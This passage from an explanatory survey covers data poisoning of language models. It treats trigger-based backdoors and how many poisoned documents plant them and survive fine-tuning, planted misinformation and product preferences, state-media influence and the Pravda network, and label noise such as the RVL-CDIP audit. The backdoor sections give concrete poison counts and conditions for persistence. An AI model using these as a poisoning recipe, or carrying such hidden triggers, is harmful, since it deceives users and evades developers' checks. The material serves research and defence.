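Souly and colleagues checked the pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words. Because training from scratch is expensive, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar backdoors, whatever the rate.

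The researchers found the same in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack needed almost the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula they fitted to these results implies that the larger dataset requires only three or four more, though they warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, again across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000.

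The number is not a universal constant, however. It also depends on how the developer trains the model:

- **The learning rate.** This setting controls how far the parameters move at each step. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.
- **How the poison is spread out.** Training programs usually process examples in batches and adjust the parameters once per batch. When many poisoned examples shared a batch, the attack needed more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor.
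- **When the poison appears.** In the Llama experiments, examples spread evenly through fine-tuning worked best. Examples placed only at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean data that followed weakened the backdoor.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues observed this pattern but did not establish its cause. The mixture formula suggests one explanation. In the averaging example, clean and poisoned points pull on the same parameter, so adding clean points reduces the shift. Now suppose that a model has a parameter w for ordinary text and a separate parameter v that affects only what comes after the trigger. If clean documents never contain the trigger, the clean loss does not depend on v:

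L(w, v) = (1 − e) × L_clean(w) + e × L_poison(v)

The best value of v minimises L_poison and is the same for every poison rate e above zero. Adding clean documents lowers e but does not change the best value of v.

The poison rate still affects how fast v moves. Each training step shifts v by an average amount proportional to e. Over a run of N documents, the total shift is therefore roughly proportional to

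e × N = number of poisoned documents

Doubling the clean data almost halves e, but it also nearly doubles the number of steps, so the two effects cancel. The same reasoning could explain why 100 documents failed, because v has to move a certain distance before the output changes. It also fits the effect of the learning rate, which multiplies every shift.

Real models have no separate parameter for each phrase, so training on clean text can disturb a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in it. Souly and colleagues mention another possible factor, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments do not separate them.

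If the first explanation is right, the share of poisoned data should matter again when the trigger is a common phrase, because the phrase's ordinary uses in clean text would move v in the opposite direction. Souly and colleagues used triggers that clean text would almost never contain, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### What survives later training

Developers normally fine-tune a language model before releasing it, and this could remove a backdoor planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested their 72 models without fine-tuning them.

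Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, first on sample replies and then on pairs of replies. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

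| Planted behaviour | Measurable effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Writing gibberish after a trigger | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the user's prompt after a trigger | Yes |
| Favouring one product or a false fact, with no trigger | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | No |

When the trigger was absent, the models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as fluently as clean ones. Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack with less poison, and it still clearly survived when the poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens.

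All the models in the 2024 study trained on the same amount of data, so the study could not separate the effect of the poison's share of the data from the effect of its total amount. Measured in tokens, its result is close to the later one from Souly and colleagues. The 2024 attack was clearly effective when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 tokens and worked with 420,000. The comparison is rough because the poisoned documents differed in length and only the 2024 models had been fine-tuned.

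The harmful-request backdoor may have failed because safety training teaches the opposite behaviour, refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning contains nothing so directly opposed to writing gibberish after a strange string. Alternatively, the models may have been too weak to learn the backdoor properly. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the trigger still changed the replies to harmful requests, but often made them incoherent.

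An experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that training a model in the opposite behaviour can weaken a backdoor. They took models that switched to German after the trigger and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. A developer facing an unknown backdoor might not know which behaviour to train against, as the researchers did.

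Further training on ordinary clean text weakened the backdoor more slowly. In one test, Pythia learned the backdoor from five batches of poisoned data near the end of a run of 143,000 batches. The backdoor's success rate declined gradually over the remaining clean batches, but the backdoor was still there at the end. In the Llama experiments, however, a long period of clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate almost to zero.

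Newer results are also mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted during fine-tuning that worked more than 90% of the time when 2% of the examples were poisoned. DPO training on clean data then deactivated it in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and found that backdoors planted in pretraining can survive later training, more often in larger models. It also found that the effect weakens sharply at lower poison rates.

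Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family survived safety training, particularly in the larger models. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which gives an attacker much more control than a few pages on the web. Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether fine-tuning will remove a backdoor. Unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model, is a more targeted remedy.

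### How far the 250-document result extends

The figure of 250 comes from backdoors that make a model write gibberish, a behaviour that is easy to learn and does little harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules, which earlier studies found harder to plant. The Llama experiments partly address this, because those models learned to comply with harmful requests from a near-constant number of examples. But the attacker in those experiments could alter the fine-tuning data, which is usually much harder to reach than the open web.

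The 72 models were also limited in size, with at most 13 billion parameters. NIST cites the example of a model with 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, about 40 times as many of each. If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up about 0.000004% of the tokens. No experiment here tested a pretraining attack at that scale.

The poisoned documents were also long, averaging about 1,680 tokens. The planted comments in the study of Common Crawl pages averaged fewer than 38 words, so 250 of them would contain only a small fraction as much poisoned text. An attacker might need many more comments, or might fail no matter how many they posted.

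Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to plant the same number of documents. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting a chosen page into the training data, and that anyone who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page longer. The experiments do not show whether one very long page could replace 250 shorter ones, because all the poisoned documents came from the same range of lengths.

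## False claims and propaganda in training text

False claims in training text can affect a model's answers without a trigger, unlike a backdoor. A model trained on enough false statements about a vaccine may repeat them to anyone who asks about it, even if the people who wrote those statements never thought about AI.

### How repetition shifts an answer

As with "vegetative" and "scanning", a model learns competing answers in proportion to how often each appears in its data. If f documents give a false answer to a question and t documents give the true one, in similar words, the false answer gets a probability of

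p = f / (f + t)

If 100 of a million documents answer a question correctly and an attacker adds 300 that answer it falsely, the poison rate is only 0.03%, but 75% of the documents that answer the question are false. If 30,000 documents answer it correctly, the same 300 bring that share to about 1%. The rest of the dataset does not affect this share. A false claim competes with every true statement on the same subject, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger, which has almost no competition from clean text.

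The formula treats each question in isolation. A real model also generalises from related text, so planted claims can affect its answers to questions that none of the planted documents answered.

Standard benchmarks easily miss such changes because they spread their questions over many subjects. Suppose a medical benchmark has 1,000 questions, two of them on the poisoned subject, and a clean model gets 60% right. If the poison turns both answers from right to wrong, the score falls to 59.8%. Two clean models that differ only in their random starting parameters could easily score further apart than that. Many benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and a model may pick the right option from a list but still give bad advice when it writes freely.

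### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (one in 100,000) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the original data, but the two groups scored the same on the open benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical language models.

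The researchers propose a remedy that checks the model's output without changing the model. A program compares the medical claims in the output with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as relationships, for example that a certain drug treats a certain disease. The program flags claims that do not match the graph.

This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, a figure known as its recall. Its precision, the share of flagged content that really was harmful, follows from the F1 score of 85.7% that Alber and colleagues report:

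F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a recall of 91.9%, the precision comes to about 80%. For every 1,000 harmful passages, the check would catch 919, miss 81 and wrongly flag about 225 harmless ones.

Precision also depends on how common harmful passages are. If harmless passages were ten times as common as in the test, and the program wrongly flagged the same fraction of them, it would raise about 2,250 false alarms for the same 919 catches, and precision would fall to 29%. The graph contains only what its compilers have entered, so a correct but recent finding could look like an error.

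### A preference for one company

Victoria Graf and colleagues, who estimated that planted comments could reach about 0.13% of crawled pages, also tested how such text affects a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, they chose three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 of these into the training data and kept the other 20 for testing.

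They then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. For each test question, they compared the probability of the answer favouring the first company with the probability of the same answer with the company names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference.

At a poison rate of 0.01%, the largest model scored 71.2%, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. The test questions were not in the training data, so the model had learned a general preference rather than just memorised sentences.

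Larger models trained on more text, about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same poison rate gave them more poisoned tokens. Sorting some of the results by the approximate number of poisoned tokens gives a fairly regular pattern:

| Parameters | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Rise in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
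| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

As with backdoors, the amount of poisoned data seems to predict the effect better than its share of the training data does. This may be because ordinary web pages rarely compare these companies so directly, so the planted answers have few competing answers. The effect might be different for a claim that thousands of clean pages contradict.

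Fine-tuning on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour removed most of the effect. At the 0.01% rate, the largest model then scored 54.6%, against 51.3% for its clean counterpart, which narrowed the gap from 18.7 points to 3.3. In the smallest model, the gap narrowed much less, from 9.5 points to 5.5. Graf and colleagues also tried poison without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which looks more like an ordinary comment and is harder to filter out. After fine-tuning, this version had no measurable effect on the largest model, even at the 0.1% rate.

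If the trend continued, fine-tuning would leave little of such a preference in the much larger models that companies sell, but it may not continue. The effect that remained was no smaller at 1.3 billion parameters than at 709 million, and with 20 test questions per pair of companies, a difference of a point or two could be chance. The product preference that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the larger models had absorbed at least as much of the poison as the small ones, so the results don't suggest that larger models resist it in the first place.

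Graf and colleagues expect attacks to be easier in languages with less text online, where fewer planted pages can dominate a subject. A government that controls its country's press can also dominate a subject, without meaning to attack a model.

### State media in the training data

In May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues published six studies of this effect, five of them about China, in *State media control influences large language models*. Chinese authorities send newspapers scripted articles to print. The researchers combined 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to such scripts with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media.

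The first study searched CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, for wording from the state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared enough five-word sequences with those articles to count as a match. The share ranged from 3% to 24% for documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, but was close to the average for documents about football or the weather. Two assistants checked pairs just above the cutoff; one judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had reached other parts of the web.

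Waight and colleagues report 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares wording found anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When they searched for wording shared with Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was 12. A match also does not show how a page uses the wording, so a critic's page that quotes an official speech at length would count.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the second study tested the models for memorised text. The researchers selected 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each, and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

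Repetition in the training data is a better explanation than guesswork for how the models completed the official phrases. Official language is formulaic, which could make the endings easy to guess, so the researchers counted how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the others, so the official phrases were harder to guess.

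### What extra training does

The third study was an experiment. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
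- general web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated material

The researchers fine-tuned every version of the model on the same English examples so that it could answer questions, then asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a model without the extra pretraining. If the documents had no effect, about half the answers would be judged more favourable.

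After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it happened almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy, while the version trained on general web pages still answered that it is an autocracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

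The experiment shows that scripted news can cause this shift, but probably exaggerates its size. The model was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, and recent examples tend to have more influence than earlier ones. In commercial pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese training text has its largest effect on answers in Chinese, commercial models should answer more favourably about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing the original language of either. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the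 time. On other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so each company's larger model showed this difference more often. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

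Because researchers' questions may differ from those people ask, the fifth study used 822 real messages to ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It found the same lean.

The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the national-language answers favoured those in power. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Sweden, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

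By the time these results appeared, companies had replaced the tested models. The researchers repeated the country comparison with GPT-5.5, then ChatGPT's latest model, and found the same pattern across 38 countries, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. They also repeated the phrase test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, newer and larger models complete more of the phrases.

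Part of that increase may come from the new method. The researchers now accept a match anywhere in the model's reply instead of only at the start. They rescored the old replies in the same way, but the new models could write replies four times as long, which makes a match more likely. They also told the new models, but not the old ones, to continue the text without commentary.

### Language, fine-tuning or the press

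On other subjects, the models' Chinese answers were no more favourable than their English ones. This counts against the simpler explanation that the Chinese text in their training data is more polite or positive in general.

People may also write more warmly about their own country, whoever controls the press. This tendency probably explains part of the gap for China, since even general Chinese web pages made Llama 2's answers more favourable. But it doesn't easily explain why scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones on similar topics. It also fits poorly with the results for the 37 countries, because Swedes and Norwegians write about their own countries too.

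But countries with less press freedom also differ in other ways. Some of the least free countries in the comparison, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have languages with little text online. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in such languages, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a controlled press from that of scarce data. They did rule out some other explanations. The pattern held with Spanish in place of English and with other measures of media freedom. It mostly disappeared when they asked the models about the United States or China instead of the home country, although the models' answers were somewhat more favorable to China in the languages of less free countries.

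Fine-tuning could also create a gap between languages. If a company fine-tunes its model more thoroughly in English, the English answers may become more balanced while the Chinese ones stay closer to the pretraining data. The Llama experiment supports this, because the effect of the extra articles shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese. The size of the gap in a commercial model is therefore a poor measure of how much state media it trained on. But uneven fine-tuning would only expose a lean the model had already learned from its pretraining data.

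A developer can also bias a model directly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions about China, in English as well as in Chinese. A gap that large in both languages suggests that the developer's own choices contributed to it.

Together, the studies make it likely that state control of the press has shifted the answers of commercial models, though by an unknown amount. To measure the shift, a company would have to train the same model with and without the state's influence on its data. Leaving out scripted articles would not remove that influence, because censorship also keeps criticism from being published.

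According to Good Authority, the researchers have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models. China's scripted news is therefore not data poisoning in the strict sense, because its writers intended it for newspaper readers.

### The Pravda network

Russia's Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt to put propaganda into AI training text. The network, which has no connection with the newspaper *Pravda*, consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). One of the sites attracts fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, The Decoder reports. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, proposed that the intended readers are AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. The group's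 researchers describe this intent only as potential in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

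Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers did both, using a Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the other answers that cited a Pravda site treated it with caution, though about a third of those presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

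The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies used different questions, chatbots and scoring. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for wording them to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. Their own sample was small, and five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The writer calls the test anecdotal, and the companies may have changed their systems since March.

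Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the 34 citations. The other 20 came from questions the researchers wrote to match obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of question.

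That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a campaign that floods the web with false articles should also succeed mainly where there is little else to find, as the formula for competing claims predicts. An obscure subject and a deliberate campaign can both contribute to the same answer, and Lawfare describes disinformation as exploiting data voids. The citations show where the network's articles appear in answers, but not why its owners publish them.

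They also reveal little about training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has usually just found it through search, and even NewsGuard's report refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". The network's content could plausibly enter training data through Wikipedia, since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite the network. To find out whether Pravda articles have affected models through training, researchers could search open training datasets for them, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese scripts, and then question the models with web search switched off.

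## Wrong and biased labels in classification

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. It usually learns from labels that people have assigned, so it can learn their mistakes and any prejudice they share.

### How people make labels

A labelling project usually starts with instructions that define the categories. Annotators, who may be experts, employees or crowd workers, then choose a category for each example. When several people label the same example, the developer often keeps the majority's choice.

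Majority voting is good at correcting careless mistakes. If 11 annotators work independently and each picks the right one of two categories 80% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time. But if an example is so misleading that each annotator has only a 40% chance of getting it right, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so adding annotators makes the label less likely to be correct.

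Labelling software can also bias annotators towards the same answer. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known image datasets by asking at least 11 people to name each object. Their software suggested a category, and some annotators seem to have accepted the suggestion when they were unsure. For kitchen objects in the COCO dataset, annotators chose the suggested category 16.8 percentage points more often than people who saw no suggestion. In KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the suggestion made little difference.

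### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise means differences between a dataset's labels and the correct ones. Researchers sort it by what makes a wrong label more likely.

| Kind of noise | What the chance of a wrong label depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing; it is the same for every example | An annotator presses the wrong key |
| Class-dependent | The correct category | Annotators often take huskies for wolves, but rarely wolves for huskies |
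| Example-dependent | The details of the example | Doctors misread blurred scans more often than sharp ones |

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) traces class-dependent noise to similar categories and example-dependent noise to difficult or poor-quality examples.

Uniform noise often averages out. Take two categories, letter and memo, and suppose that each label has a chance r of being flipped to the other category. Among pages that look alike to the model, let p be the share that really are letters. The share labelled "letter" is then

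p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

If r is 10%, a true share of 60% becomes 58%, and a true share of 40% becomes 42%. As long as r is below 50%, the more common label is still the right one, so a model that predicts it makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels. With more categories, the errors spread over more wrong answers and do even less harm. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives the limit for K categories as 1 − 1/K, or almost 94% for 16 categories, if training uses a suitably robust loss. In practice the tolerance is lower, especially with a small dataset or a large model that can memorise individual wrong labels.

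Class-dependent noise moves the boundary between categories. Suppose annotators label 30% of letters as memos but never label memos as letters. If the true share of letters in a group of similar pages is p, the share labelled "letter" is 0.7p, which exceeds one half only when p is above 71%. The model still recognises obvious letters, but it calls a page a memo even when 60% of similar pages are letters. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites research in which class-dependent noise at a rate of 20% cut test accuracy by up to about 20%.

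Example-dependent noise can teach a model a false rule. If annotators label every letter that has a subject line as a memo, the model never sees such a letter with the right label. It learns that a subject line means a memo, even if only 3% of letters have one and the overall error rate is tiny. Repeating the labelling may not help. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) added noise to the same data ten times. Example-dependent noise, produced with a language model, repeatedly mislabelled the same examples, while uniform noise showed no such pattern.

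### What wrong labels do to a test score

Wrong labels in a test set also distort the measured accuracy. With two categories, a model gets a point when it is right and the label is right, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too. If the true accuracy is a and the flip rate is r, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

A model that is right 95% of the time, tested on labels with a flip rate of 10%, scores

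0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

or 86%. A perfect model would score 90%. The noise also shrinks the differences between models by a factor of 1 − 2r, so a true gap of 5 points looks like 4.

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. On that assumption, no model of reasonable quality can score above 1 − r. A higher score therefore suggests that the model has learned the annotators' mistakes.

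### The RVL-CDIP audit

RVL-CDIP is the standard dataset for testing software that sorts documents by type. It contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, taken from an archive that tobacco companies had to make public after lawsuits in the United States. Its creators never published definitions of the categories. The original labels probably came from staff at the library that hosted the archive.

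In October 2026, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reported a check of every page. They wrote definitions for the categories, and seven student volunteers spent about two years comparing the pages with them. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong:

- 5.2% of pages fitted none of the 16 categories
- 3.8% belonged in a different category
- 1.5% fitted more than one category

The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Many of the errors went in one direction, as in class-dependent noise. When the reviewers moved a letter to another category, they chose memos 84% of the time.

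The 10.5% figure depends on the researchers' definitions, and another team might separate letters from memos differently. By these definitions, though, the true rate is more likely to be higher than lower, because the project leader rechecked every label that a volunteer had called wrong or doubtful but only a sample of those called correct.

The best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, which is higher than a model would get if it sorted every page correctly. The test set has 40,000 pages, and reviewers found a better category for 1,166 of them. The model with the best score disagrees with only 480 labels. Even if all 480 disagreements fell on those 1,166 pages, the model would still have chosen the wrong category for the other 686.

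Larson and Leach could not examine that model, because its developer has not released it, but they saw the same behaviour in others. LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a page's text, layout and image, gave the original wrong label to 76% of the 1,166 pages and the corrected one to 16%. A much simpler classifier, which only counts words, gave the original wrong label to 57%. The dataset also contains hundreds of copies of a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", most of them labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels classified every placeholder page in the test set as an advertisement, including 11 pages that had other labels.

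To measure the harm, Larson and Leach corrected the test labels and left out pages with no single clear category. They then retrained the models on corrected labels. They also tested the models on 1,002 newer documents from other sources. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the models.

| Model | Original test labels | Corrected test labels | Corrected test labels, after retraining | New documents | New documents, after retraining |
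|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image) | 89.3 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 61.4 | 73.1 |
| DiT (image) | 92.8 | 93.1 | 95.9 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3 | 93.1 | 95.7 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | 94.8 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 83.7 | 97.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (never trained on RVL-CDIP) | 54.0 | 58.7 | – | 93.1 | – |

Correcting the test labels raised most scores, but LayoutLMv3's score fell by 0.2 points because it had been marked correct for repeating labelling errors. SigLIP 2, which had not been trained on the wrong labels, gained 4.7 points.

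Retraining helped far more on the new documents than on the original test set. LayoutLMv3 improved by 13.4 points on the new documents, almost entirely on handwritten pages. It recognised 16% to 31% of these pages when trained on the original labels, depending on the training run, and 93% when trained on the corrected ones. The reviewers had found about 1,800 handwritten pages under other labels, such as scientific report and budget, which may explain much of the change. However, the researchers chose the new documents themselves, using the same definitions as for the corrected labels, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning their conventions.

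### Duplicates, stamped codes and a single source

Overlap between the training and test sets was another reason, besides wrong labels, that high scores on RVL-CDIP failed to carry over to other documents. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, such as the same form filled in with different details. A model can classify these pages by recalling the training copy. When these test pages were removed, the scores of models trained on RVL-CDIP fell by 1.8 to 4.2 points. Image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP scored about the same on the remaining pages as on the full test set, so the drop was not simply due to the remaining pages being harder.

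Most pages also carry a code that lawyers stamped on them to keep track of evidence. Documents of the same type often have neighbouring numbers, perhaps because the companies kept them in the same files. For example, nearly all the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5. A classifier that Larson and Leach trained only on features of the codes put 69% of pages in the right category, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Erasing the codes from the test pages cut the accuracy of Donut, a published model, from 95.2% to 84.2%.

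The codes also help to explain how models reproduce labels that a page's content does not support. Erasing the codes lowered image models' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points on the test pages that the reviewers could not assign to a single category, but by only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other pages. The codes, which appear only on documents from this archive, show roughly where a page sat in it, and pages from the same part of the archive tend to have the same label, right or wrong.

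All the pages predate 2006, nearly all are scans of paper, and they come from one industry. The table shows how much this matters once the labels are correct. After retraining, LayoutLMv3 did almost equally well on the original test set and the new documents, so wrong labels probably caused most of its earlier drop in performance. The models that use only the image were still 9 to 20 points worse on the new documents, which suggests that they had learned what old tobacco-industry scans look like.

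Wrong labels lowered the overall score while duplicates and codes raised it, so these faults partly cancelled out. With the labels corrected, the codes erased and the duplicated test pages removed, the retrained models scored only 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before. A believable score is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is sound.

### Personal data in the scans

The audit also found sensitive personal details on 15,956 pages, or 4% of the dataset, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, 12,800 dates of birth and 3,908 home addresses. Many belong to employees and job applicants who had no part in the lawsuits and never agreed to have their papers used to train AI. Larson and Leach had people search by hand because automatic tools were unreliable. One of the four tools they tested missed about 30% of the pages with a Social Security number.

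The researchers replaced most of the personal details with invented ones of the same kind and blanked out the rest. They then compared a classifier's predictions on the original and altered versions of 445 résumés, and none of the predictions changed. The personal details had exposed people to identity theft without making the classifier more accurate. The original dataset is still available online.

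### When annotators share a prejudice

A well-known example of biased labels comes from the data used to train software that detects abusive posts. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied widely used collections of tweets that annotators had labelled for hate speech or offensive language. Annotators had labelled tweets as toxic more often when they contained features of African American English, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. Classifiers trained on these collections learned this pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as they were to label other tweets offensive.

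This is example-dependent noise, because the chance of a wrong label depends on the wording of the tweet. A majority vote cannot correct it if most annotators misread the dialect in the same way. Better instructions did help, because annotators who knew that a tweet was probably in African American English were less likely to call it offensive.

A 2022 follow-up study by Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Both studies concern particular posts and annotators, so the size of the effect may be different in today's moderation systems. But they show that the choice of annotators can determine which group a classifier treats unfairly.

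Annotators can differ in lasting ways even on a task with no obvious connection to prejudice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Some were consistently stricter than others, and certain pairs of annotators tended to accept each other's reasoning.

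### Whether disagreement is error

These results bear on a dispute about what a label should record. One side holds that every example has one correct answer, so disagreement means that somebody is wrong. The other holds that people can reasonably give different answers to some questions, such as whether a remark is offensive. On this view, a majority vote discards information. If six of ten people find a remark offensive, a model trained only on the label "offensive" cannot learn that four did not. Supporters of this view would keep all the answers and train the model to predict how they are divided.

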